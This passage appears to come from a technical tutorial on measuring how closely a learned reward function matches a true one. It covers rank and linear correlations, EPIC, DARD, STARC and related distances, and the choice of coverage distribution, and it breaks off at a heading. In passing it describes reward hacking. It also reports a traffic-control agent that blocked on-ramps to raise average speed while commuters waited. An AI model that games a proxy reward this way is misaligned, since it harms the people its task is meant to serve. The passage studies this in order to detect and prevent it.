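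**Outliers.** Suppose the true rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and the learned rewards are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100. The learned reward reverses the order of the first four steps. Pearson's r is still 0.999, because the one large value accounts for nearly all the variation, while Spearman's ρ is 0.

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a different kind of data, the success rates of robot policies trained under different learned rewards. For one pair of reward designs, the success rates of nine methods on two tasks correlated with r = 0.952 and ρ = 0.845. Two of the nine were baselines that did not use the learned rewards, so their scores were identical under both designs. *WorldArena 2.0* warns that including such baselines, and pooling tasks, can strengthen the correlation.

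Researchers prefer Spearman's ρ partly because it is resistant to outliers. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this reason for using ρ to test penalties for uncertainty in a learned model of an environment. With a reward function, however, this resistance can hide the worst errors. If the true rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the learned ones are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, ρ is 1 and Pearson's r is 0.74. An optimiser will favour the step with the learned reward of 50, so r gives the more useful warning. Neither coefficient will drop much if the inflated reward belongs to a state that the sample rarely includes.

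Many tasks have a sparse reward, which is zero everywhere except at the goal, so most steps are tied. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the goal step and 0 for 99 others. The learned reward is also 1 at the goal, but it gives each of the other steps a slightly different value between 0 and 0.001. Pearson's r is almost exactly 1, but Spearman's ρ is only 0.17, because the 99 steps all share an average rank of 50 under the true reward and have ranks 1 to 99 under the learned reward. The shortcut formula for ρ assumes no ties and wrongly gives 0.51.

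Rounding the learned rewards to two decimal places raises ρ to 1. This is reasonable here if episodes are short, but over thousands of steps, even 0.001 per step can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

A learned reward that is a curved function of the true reward can rank every step correctly but distort the sizes of the rewards. If it squares the true rewards in the path example, the steady path is worth 12 and the early path 25, so the agent again chooses the wrong path. A curve that bends upwards favours a few large rewards over many small ones and makes gambles look better than they are. A curve that levels off does the opposite.

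*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports Pearson's r alongside Spearman's ρ because two measures with the same ρ but very different r have differently shaped distributions of values.

A scatter plot of learned reward against true reward distinguishes these cases. An outlier appears as one distant point beside a shapeless cloud, a sparse reward as a thin stripe of points at zero, and a curved relationship as a curve. Drawing both axes through zero also shows the problem with endings, because steps with negative true reward but positive learned reward all fall in the same quadrant.

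Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published plots of this kind for two simulated tasks, with a point for every combination of state and action in each of ten training runs. One task involved choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network, and the other involved a firefighter in a burning high-rise. The points for the road task lay almost exactly on the diagonal. The fit was visibly looser in the firefighter task, where the true reward followed rules that depended on the situation and were harder to learn. Most of this difference disappears if we look only at how often the learned and true rewards agreed on which of two trajectories was better, which was at least 98% of the time in both tasks.

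### Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

That check is an example of *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs that both rewards put in the same order. Kendall's τ is a correlation coefficient built from the same counts. Muslimani and colleagues use a version called τ-b, which allows for ties:

τ-b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the two rewards put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the first reward ties, and Y those that only the second ties. For the robot in the hall, the two rewards agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs of transitions and disagree on one, so τ-b = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and pairwise accuracy is 90%. Without ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so reporting both adds no information.

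When there are ties, τ-b and accuracy can differ greatly. In the sparse task above, τ-b is 0.14, but accuracy is 100% if the evaluator leaves out pairs with equal true reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted two trajectories as equal if their totals differed by less than 0.04, and noted that this affected fewer than 7% of comparisons. A paper should report how it treated ties and how many pairs were tied.

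Kendall's τ is easier to interpret than Spearman's ρ but contains no more information about the sizes of rewards. Over the six steps of the path example, τ-b is 1 and every untied pair is in the right order.

Muslimani and colleagues apply τ-b to trajectories, or to probability distributions over them, and call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They designed it to compare a reward with a person's preferences, but it can also compare two rewards. Potential shaping does not change the coefficient if all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. In a study with 11 practitioners, their success rate at choosing rewards that produced good policies rose by 41% when they had access to the coefficient. This is encouraging, though the group was small and the task was simple.

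*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this coefficient to compare learned rewards with true ones, partly because training policies in its environments is expensive. The paper also lists as an advantage that the coefficient covers the ranking of all trajectories, not only the highest-ranked. That can be a weakness when training a policy. In the earlier example of a hundred policies, the learned reward ranks the worst one first and the rest correctly, yet Spearman's ρ was 0.94. Kendall's τ is 0.96 and pairwise accuracy is 98%, since only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong.

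The coefficient also needs enough preferences to be reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicted which reward functions would produce preferred agents in a racing game, and found the prediction reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The full dataset had 400, but the main experiments collected just 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably did little to improve their results.

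In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of coefficient matters in practice for language models. They trained ten reward models, each on preference data with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how well the two rewards agreed and what share of the possible improvement in the true reward a policy achieved when optimised for the learned one.

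They optimised the policies with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates several responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the language model's weights. With five responses to each prompt, the four measures predicted the policies' results about equally well. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and those results.

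| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson's r | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |

The differences are within the reported uncertainty. This may be because all the reward models had the same kind of fault. Reversing labels at random is unlikely to produce the single inflated rewards or strongly curved relationships that make the coefficients disagree. None of the measures predicted especially well, and Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

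How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on which responses were compared. For PPO, it predicted best when the better response in each pair came from near the top of the true ranking and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-n, it predicted best when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimisation, which moves the policy towards higher-ranked responses, so errors among high-scoring responses matter more.

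### Agreement among the highest scores

In their IR³ paper of February 2026, Beigi and colleagues also directly measured agreement on the highest-scoring responses for their five reconstructed reward models. For each prompt, their method takes one response from the fine-tuned language model and four from the model before fine-tuning. A network learns to score the fine-tuned model's response highest, and its scores are the reconstructed reward. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

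Besides the two correlations and pairwise accuracy, they measured the overlap between the top 10% of responses under each reward. They did this because *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, happens among high-scoring responses, and a correlation over the whole sample can miss important disagreements there.

| Reward model | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r | Pairwise accuracy | Top-tenth overlap |
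| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| Average as published | 0.865 | 0.885 | 85.8% | 91.1% |

Averaging the rows gives 0.862, 0.888, 86.1% and 91.4%, which differ slightly from the published averages. The highest Spearman correlation in the table is 0.89, but the paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration.

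Chance alone would give an overlap of about 10%, but the overlap implied by the correlation is a better baseline. If both scores followed a bell curve and the errors were equally large at every level, an r of 0.885 would imply a ρ of about 0.88, a pairwise accuracy of about 85% and a top-tenth overlap of about 67%. The published ρ and accuracy are close to these figures, so they add little to r. The published overlap is far higher, at 91.1%. Either the reconstructions are more accurate for high-scoring responses, or the top tenth score so far above the rest that they are easy to identify.

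However, all four measures rank the five reconstructions in the same order, so the overlap didn't change the judgment of any of them. The study gives a good reason to check the top of the ranking, but it has no case in which the correlation looked fine and the overlap revealed a problem.

Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, because the network is trained only to compare responses to the same prompt. That constant can move all the responses to one prompt into or out of the top tenth, and it can lower a correlation computed over all prompts together. An evaluator of such a method should therefore also compute the measures within each prompt, where the constant has no effect.

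Top-tenth overlap is also incomplete, because it shows how many items are wrongly in the top tenth but not how bad they are. In the example of the hundred policies, the learned reward ranks the worst policy first and the nine best next, yet the overlap is still 90%. Reporting the average true score of the learned reward's top tenth, along with the true score of its first choice, would show how bad such errors are.

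The measure works best for complete responses, episodes or policies. In a maze, for example, the single steps with the highest true reward may all be arrivals at the goal, which almost any learned reward will score highly. The measure also needs a large sample. With 30 episodes, the top tenth contains only three, so one more or one fewer match changes the overlap by 33 percentage points.

### Which measure to report

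For numerical rewards, it makes sense to report both r and ρ on the same samples and include a scatter plot. The other measures are useful for particular kinds of data.

| Measure | What a perfect score preserves | What it can miss | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson's r | Relative sizes, up to a positive multiplier and a constant | A constant that stops the agent from finishing; errors on ordinary steps when a few large values dominate | Step rewards, after correction for shaping; returns when outcomes depend on chance |
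| Spearman's ρ | Order | Errors in size that reverse a sum or an average | Policies ranked by average return; step rewards with zeros added after the end; data with outliers |
| Kendall's τ-b | Order, counted pair by pair | The same errors in size as ρ | Rankings with some ties, or when readers need a figure they can translate into pairs |
| Pairwise accuracy | Which of two items is better | Errors in size; how serious each wrong pair is; ties, unless the paper states how it counts them | True data that consist of comparisons instead of numbers |
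| Top-tenth overlap | Which items belong in the top tenth | Order within the top tenth; how bad the wrong items are | Large sets of responses or policies, alongside r or ρ, when an optimiser will favour the highest scores |

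## Removing differences that do not change behaviour

A learned reward can lead an agent to all the same decisions as the true reward and still correlate negatively with it. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and the agent chooses its next state at each step. The true reward is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the best policy is to alternate between the states. The learned reward equals the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2. The shaping adds 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8 to the reward for moving from A to B, 2 for moving back, and 0.2 for staying in B.

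| Transition | True reward | Learned reward | Either reward after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| A to B | 1 | −0.8 | 0.275 |
| B to A | 0 | 2 | 0.225 |
| B to B | 0 | 0.2 | −0.225 |

Pearson's r between the two uncorrected rewards is −0.65. But starting from A, both rewards give a return of 5.26 for alternating forever and 0 for staying in A. Starting from B, every policy's learned return is exactly 2 higher than its true return. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, so rejecting the learned reward because of this correlation would be a mistake.

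Shaping can also make a bad reward correlate well with the true reward. For example, a learned reward that gives 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise has a raw correlation of −0.33 with the true reward. Its best policy from A is to move to B and stay there, which has a true return of 1 instead of 5.26. Adding the same shaping to both rewards, this time with Φ(B) = −20, raises the correlation to 0.999 without changing either reward's best policy. Something like this could happen in a benchmark whose true reward includes a large bonus for progress, if the learned reward has the same bonus but is wrong about everything else.

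### How EPIC removes shaping

The last column of the table comes from the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. EPIC rewrites each reward in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation, and then computes the Pearson correlation between the results. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, S′)] − E[R(s, U, S′)] − γE[R(S, U, S′)]

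where E is an average, S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and U is a randomly drawn action. The second term is the discounted average reward for leaving the next state s′. The third subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state s, and the fourth subtracts the discounted average over everything.

In the example, with all states equally likely, the true reward averages 0.5 for leaving A, 0 for leaving B and 0.25 overall. The corrected reward for moving from A to B is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. For the shaped reward, the averages are −0.4, 1.1 and 0.35, and the corrected reward for the same move is −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.275. The other three transitions also match, so the correlation between the two corrected rewards is 1.

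This works because a potential affects all the moves out of a state equally. Raising Φ(s) by 1 takes 1 off every reward for leaving s, so it also takes 1 off their average, and subtracting the average cancels the change. Raising Φ(s′) by 1 adds γ to the reward for entering s′ but takes 1 off the average reward for leaving it. The second term multiplies that average by γ, so these changes cancel too. What remains is the same for every transition, and the last term removes it. Adding a constant doesn't change Pearson's r, so Gleave and colleagues leave the last term out when they estimate EPIC from samples. For the bad reward that favours staying in B, EPIC gives a correlation of −0.38 with or without the added shaping.

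Papers usually report EPIC as a Pearson distance, D = √[(1 − r)/2], which converts back to r = 1 − 2D². A distance of 0.1 means r = 0.98, 0.3 means r = 0.82, and 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, means r = 0.5. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, so a reader who assumes the midpoint means no correlation could mistake them for negatively correlated ones.

In large tasks, the evaluator correlates the rewards on one batch of sampled transitions and computes the averages from another batch of sampled states and actions. With 4,096 samples in each, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. They estimated that training the policies needed for the rollout method would take more than four hours on the same task.

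### Returns and random starting states

In the PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. Gleave and colleagues wrote a sparse reward, which gives 1 near the origin, and a dense one that adds a term for the change in distance from the origin. The two rewards differ only by shaping, so they are equivalent. The EPIC distance between them was less than 0.001, but the distance based on episode returns was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37.

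Correlating returns failed because the starting position was random. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, and Pearson's r ignores this only if every episode starts in the same state. In the two-state example, an agent that alternates between the states has a true return of 5.26 from A and 4.74 from B, while an agent that stays put has a return of 0 from either. Shaping leaves the returns from A unchanged but raises those from B to 6.74 and 2, so r is 0.93. If Φ(B) were −20, r would be 0.19. Computing the correlation separately for each starting state gives an r of 1. If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the discounted potential of the last state also remains in the return.

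The same experiment tested a different correction, which uses gradient descent to adjust the scale and potential of one reward until it is as close as possible to the other. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours, and the method put the equivalent rewards 0.58 apart because the optimiser failed to find a match that existed. Like training a policy, this method can give a wrong result when optimisation fails.

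Comparing returns can still add information when the rewards have similar shaping. In Hopper, the EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflipping reward was about 0.71, whether or not both favoured the same direction. The distance between their returns was smaller when they did.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages pair states at random. In the two-state example every pair is a possible move, but this is unusual. The robot in the hall has five places, which give 25 ordered pairs, but only five of those pairs are moves it can make. To apply EPIC, an evaluator would need the learned reward for impossible moves, such as jumping from the spare dock to the corridor. A neural network will return a number for that jump, but its training data did not determine what the number should be.

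Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. It uses the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action, to draw the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, S″)] − E[R(s, U, S′)] − γE[R(S′, U, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ may not be reachable from S′, but the two states are usually close together.

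Wulfe and colleagues compared the methods in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving obstacles, and in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. They trained the first reward function on labels giving the shaped true reward of each step, the second on the same kind of labels for randomly paired states, including impossible moves, and the third on preferences between trajectories. The table gives each reward function's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward function.

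| Environment | Source of learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Policy's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing Balls | Labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Labels on random pairs | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Labels on random pairs | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

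In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance of 0.690 corresponds to a correlation of 0.05, even though the learned reward trained a policy as good as any in the table. Training on random pairs reduced the distance to 0.014, which suggests that the impossible moves caused the high distance. The effect may be larger than usual because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the network inputs that would behave badly on such moves.

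The Reacher results are more worrying for EPIC, because it placed the preference-based reward closer to the true reward than the label-based one, although the policy trained on the preference-based reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for the label-based reward and 0.064 for the preference-based one correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992. That difference is a poor indication of how far the return fell, from 82 to 33.

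DARD needs a model of the environment, though in these tests a learned model generally worked about as well as the real dynamics. DARD also does badly when neighbouring moves have almost the same reward, because subtracting nearby averages then leaves mostly noise. In a maze with very short time steps, Wulfe and colleagues found that a learned reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 but an EPIC distance of 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

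### STARC and rewards that depend on chance

Besides shaping, rewards can differ harmlessly in how they are spread across an action's possible next states, as long as the average for the action is the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each has the same average as 2 for one and 0 for the other. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution. It also covers any change to the reward for an impossible transition, since that reward never contributes to the average. They proposed a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that removes differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution.

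A STARC distance takes three steps. The evaluator canonicalises each reward, divides it by a measure of its overall size so that scale doesn't matter, and measures how far apart the results are. A convenient canonicalisation, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the states S′ that can follow the action. V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and the evaluator computes it separately for each reward. The policy doesn't have to be good, and nobody has to train it.

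In the two-state example, choosing actions at random gives V(A) = 2.75 and V(B) = 2.25 under the true reward, so moving from A to B gets 1 − 2.75 + 0.9 × 2.25 = 0.275. VAL and DARD both produce the same four numbers as EPIC here. The methods differ only when some transitions are impossible or when the outcome of an action is uncertain or unevenly distributed.

The usual measure of size is the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If the distance is also L₂ and the canonicalised rewards average zero, the STARC distance is √[2(1 − r)], where r is their Pearson correlation. This is twice the Pearson distance and runs from 0 to 2. In his later work, Skalse uses the canonicalisation that minimises the L₂ norm, and he halves the distance. A paper that reports a STARC distance should therefore state its scale.

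STARC can detect a problem that raw correlation missed in the robot's task. Subtracting 1 from every learned reward stopped the robot from waiting forever but left r unchanged. The table shows both versions of the learned reward after VAL canonicalisation, with V computed for a robot that chooses at random among its three moves from the hall.

| Learned reward | Raw r | r after VAL | STARC distance (0 to 2) | Regret |
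| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.94 | 0.968 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Original minus 1 | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0 |

VAL distinguishes the two because V is 0 once the robot has docked, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the value of waiting more than the value of docking. EPIC would discard the constant, because adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. An evaluator who uses EPIC on a task that can end therefore has to include the finished state and give it zero reward.

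The table also shows that a high correlation after correction does not guarantee good performance. With an r of 0.968, the robot still loses all the reward it could have earned.

### What the distances guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance limits regret from above and below. Suppose the learned reward rates a second policy at least as highly as a first one. The true return lost by switching from the first to the second is then at most

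U × (best true return − worst true return) × d

where d is the STARC distance. There is also always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the choice of STARC distance, but not on the two rewards. A distance of zero therefore means that the rewards rank every policy alike. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues argue that no distance is likely to improve on it substantially.

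The bounds are less useful for interpreting any particular distance. In the robot's task, a distance of 0.25 came with a loss of the entire range of returns, so U must be about 4 or more. Someone who doesn't know U cannot tell from a distance of 0.25 whether a reward is safe to use.

EPIC also has an upper bound on regret, but it scales with the size of the reward values instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues object that the reward values can be enormous while the range of achievable returns is tiny. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next state is heads or tails, whatever the agent does. The true reward is 100 for heads and −100 for tails, plus 1 if the agent presses the left button. The learned reward is identical except that the extra 1 is for the right button. An agent trained on the learned reward presses the wrong button every time and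 gets the lowest expected true reward possible.

With uniform distributions, EPIC gives these rewards a correlation of 0.99995 and a distance of 0.005. DARD gives the same figures, because neither method averages a transition's own reward over the possible next states. VAL does, so the coin's payoffs cancel and only the preference for a button remains. The correlation is then −1 and the STARC distance is 2, its maximum. Increasing the coin's payoffs would bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero.

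Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has no upper bound of their kind in any environment. They also prove that it has no lower bound, because some pairs of rewards rank all policies the same way in every environment but have an EPIC distance above zero. They point out that nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD and that its last term still depends on impossible moves. In their example, three states form a loop and the agent's actions make no difference. Two rewards that are zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones have a DARD distance above zero, even though all policies are equally good under both.

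### Tests in random environments and in Reacher

To test how much this matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each of 49,152 pairs of random rewards, they measured the distance between the two rewards and the regret from optimising one when the other was the true reward. With the L₂ norm throughout, the distances correlated with regret at 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. A straight-line fit on STARC distance therefore accounts for 73% of the variation in regret (the square of 0.856), compared with 61% for EPIC.

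Across 223 measures built from different canonicalisations, norms and distances, VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 matched comparisons. Replacing the L₂ norm with the L₁ norm, which adds up absolute values, raised VAL's correlation with regret to 0.873. A poor choice of norm lowered the correlation far more than choosing EPIC over VAL did. With norms based on the largest single value, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation fell from 0.778 to 0.052.

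These rewards were exact tables, so every impossible transition had a definite value and no network was needed to estimate it. That may be why DARD did hardly better than EPIC here, though it did much better on learned rewards. The experiment tests the distances themselves, but not how they handle the errors that an IRL algorithm typically makes.

STARC did less well when its values had to be estimated. In Reacher, which has continuous states and actions, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four other reward functions, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

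| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward plus random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The distances are in the right order, but a reward equivalent to the true one got a distance of 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.60. Skalse and colleagues suggest this is because the estimate sums absolute values, so all noise counts as extra distance. This doesn't explain why the opposite reward came out too close to the true one. Independent errors in the two canonicalised rewards would explain both results, because they pull any correlation towards zero and any distance towards 1.41.

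An evaluator can check for this by adding random shaping to the true reward and measuring the distance between the shaped reward and the original. If the result is 0.9, no learned reward can be expected to score better than 0.9. If the simulator can start from any state, estimating V for both rewards from the same long rollouts should also help. The changes that shaping makes to the estimated values and to the rewards then cancel almost exactly, whatever actions the policy took.

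### Choosing a correction

EPIC doesn't depend on an environment's dynamics, which is useful when the reward might be used in a different environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a longer route away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. A STARC distance is specific to one environment, so an evaluator would have to compute it again for the slippery version. However, EPIC's generality means it can't have a lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can have one in arbitrary environments, since regret is always zero where the agent's choices have no effect.

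STARC is the better choice when the evaluator cares about a known environment and can simulate it. In a small environment with a table of transitions, STARC can be computed exactly, and there is little reason to prefer EPIC or DARD. In a large environment, STARC makes sense only if the check with a shaped copy gives a distance well below those of the learned rewards.

If sampling noise makes STARC unusable, the choice between EPIC and DARD depends mainly on the learned reward's inputs. If the network scores only the current state and action, its output does not depend on the next state, so impossible moves cause no problems and EPIC is suitable. If the network also takes the next state, DARD is safer, as long as the dynamics will stay the same and neighbouring moves have clearly different rewards. When actions have uncertain outcomes, averaging both rewards over the possible next states first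 also helps, and would have exposed the error in the coin example.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, considers these distances particularly suitable for offline evaluation on data that include the true rewards. But a fixed dataset may lack transitions needed to compute the averages. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, showed that EPIC deteriorates quickly when transitions are missing. They applied random shaping to a constant reward in an eight-state environment, so the canonicalised value of every transition should have been 0. It was 0 when every transition was recorded, but its standard deviation over 1,000 simulations was 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

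The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), an alternative to EPIC, averages over the next states that actually follow in the data. The potentials then no longer cancel completely, so SRRD adds four more averages to remove what is left. In a grid of 400 cells where the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. In that test, EPIC was little better than an uncorrected correlation at recognising equivalent rewards, and SRRD was much better than either.

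Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward had come from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, but often by only a few percentage points. This test shows whether rewards from the same agent resemble each other, which is weaker evidence than a test of regret. Someone whose learned reward is a network can score any transition and so needs SRRD less, though the scores for impossible transitions may still be unreliable.

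One criticism of STARC is that it relies on value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. The objection is fair for large environments, as the noisy Reacher estimates suggest. But estimating the value of a fixed random policy doesn't involve searching for good behaviour, so it can't fail by missing good behaviour, as the rollout method can.

Whichever correction it uses, a paper should report both the raw and corrected correlations, along with the discount factor and the distributions or policy used to compute the averages. Readers can then tell that shaping accounted for the whole disagreement if r rises from −0.65 to 1, or for the agreement if r falls from 0.999 to −0.38.

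## Choosing the states and actions on which rewards are compared

The correlation between two reward functions depends on how transitions are sampled, and a learned reward can match the true reward almost perfectly on one sample and badly on another. An evaluator therefore has to choose a coverage distribution, the distribution from which the transitions come. The choice matters most if someone will train an agent on the learned reward, because training changes which states the agent visits.

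### One bad state in a thousand

Suppose an evaluator samples states from a task. In 99.9% of the samples the true and learned rewards agree, at 0 in half of them and at 1 in the other half. The remaining 0.1% all come from one state, where the true reward is −1 and the learned reward is 2. Pearson's r is 0.982 and Spearman's ρ is 0.992, but an agent that maximises the learned reward and is free to stay anywhere will settle in that state, which has the lowest true reward in the task. If the sample omits that state, both coefficients are exactly 1.

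If a state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, a sample of 1,000 independent states will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Steps from the same episode are not independent, so the number of episodes can matter more than the number of steps.

Even when the sample includes the state, it gets only a thousandth of the weight in the coefficient, while the agent seeks it out. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift for a common kind of training, often used for language models, that penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(learned reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The table applies this to the example, treating each state as a response the agent can choose.

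| Penalty weight β | Share of samples from the bad state | Average true reward | Pearson's r on these samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 0.79 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | −0.96 | −1.00 |

Mild optimisation helps because the agent mostly moves from the 0s to the 1s, but strong optimisation sends it to the bad state. At β = 0.25 the agent earns more true reward than before training, even though r on its own samples is −0.82. It has almost stopped choosing the 0s, so most of the remaining variation is between the 1s and the bad state, which the two rewards rank in opposite orders. A coefficient from an optimised agent's samples is therefore hard to interpret without the average true reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* judges a reward model by the true reward of the policy trained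 on it, instead of by its prediction error.

### What a correlation guarantees on other states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much a correlation on one policy's states guarantees about another policy. They call the first one the base policy. If the learned reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, then for any new policy

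true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the rise in average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² is based on the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state and action to how often the base policy does. It equals the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

In the example, r is 0.982. An agent that visits only the states with a reward of 1 visits them twice as often as they appear in the original samples, so χ² is about 1. Its learned gain is 0.99. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.82, and the actual gain is 1.00. An agent that settles in the bad state visits it 1,000 times as often as it appears in the samples, so χ² is 999. Its learned gain is 2.99, but the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 3.01 standard deviations, and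 it actually falls by 2.99. The same correlation therefore gives a useful guarantee only for the first agent. If the new policy visits a state that the base policy never does, the formula guarantees nothing.

Other bounds behave the same way. Gleave and colleagues' regret bound for EPIC includes a multiplier K. For every transition, K times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least its frequency under each of the two optimal policies. For the agent that settles in the bad state, K is at least 1,000. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise bounds a reward model's error using its error on the training data and a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from those data.

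Laidlaw and colleagues tested how often this happens in five environments. In each, an imperfect reward correlated with the true reward on the base policy's states. They then trained policies on the imperfect reward, with and without a penalty on χ². The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
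| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, the true reward was the negative of total commute time and the imperfect reward was average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But the trained agent used the few autonomous cars it controlled to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

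These rewards were written by hand, except for the language model, where a small reward model served as the learned reward and a larger one as the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a learned reward with a small squared error on the base policy's data must correlate well with the true reward there. Many learning methods aim for low error on the training distribution, so a high correlation on that distribution is expected, and an evaluator can infer little from it about the rest of the environment.

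### The PointMaze experiment

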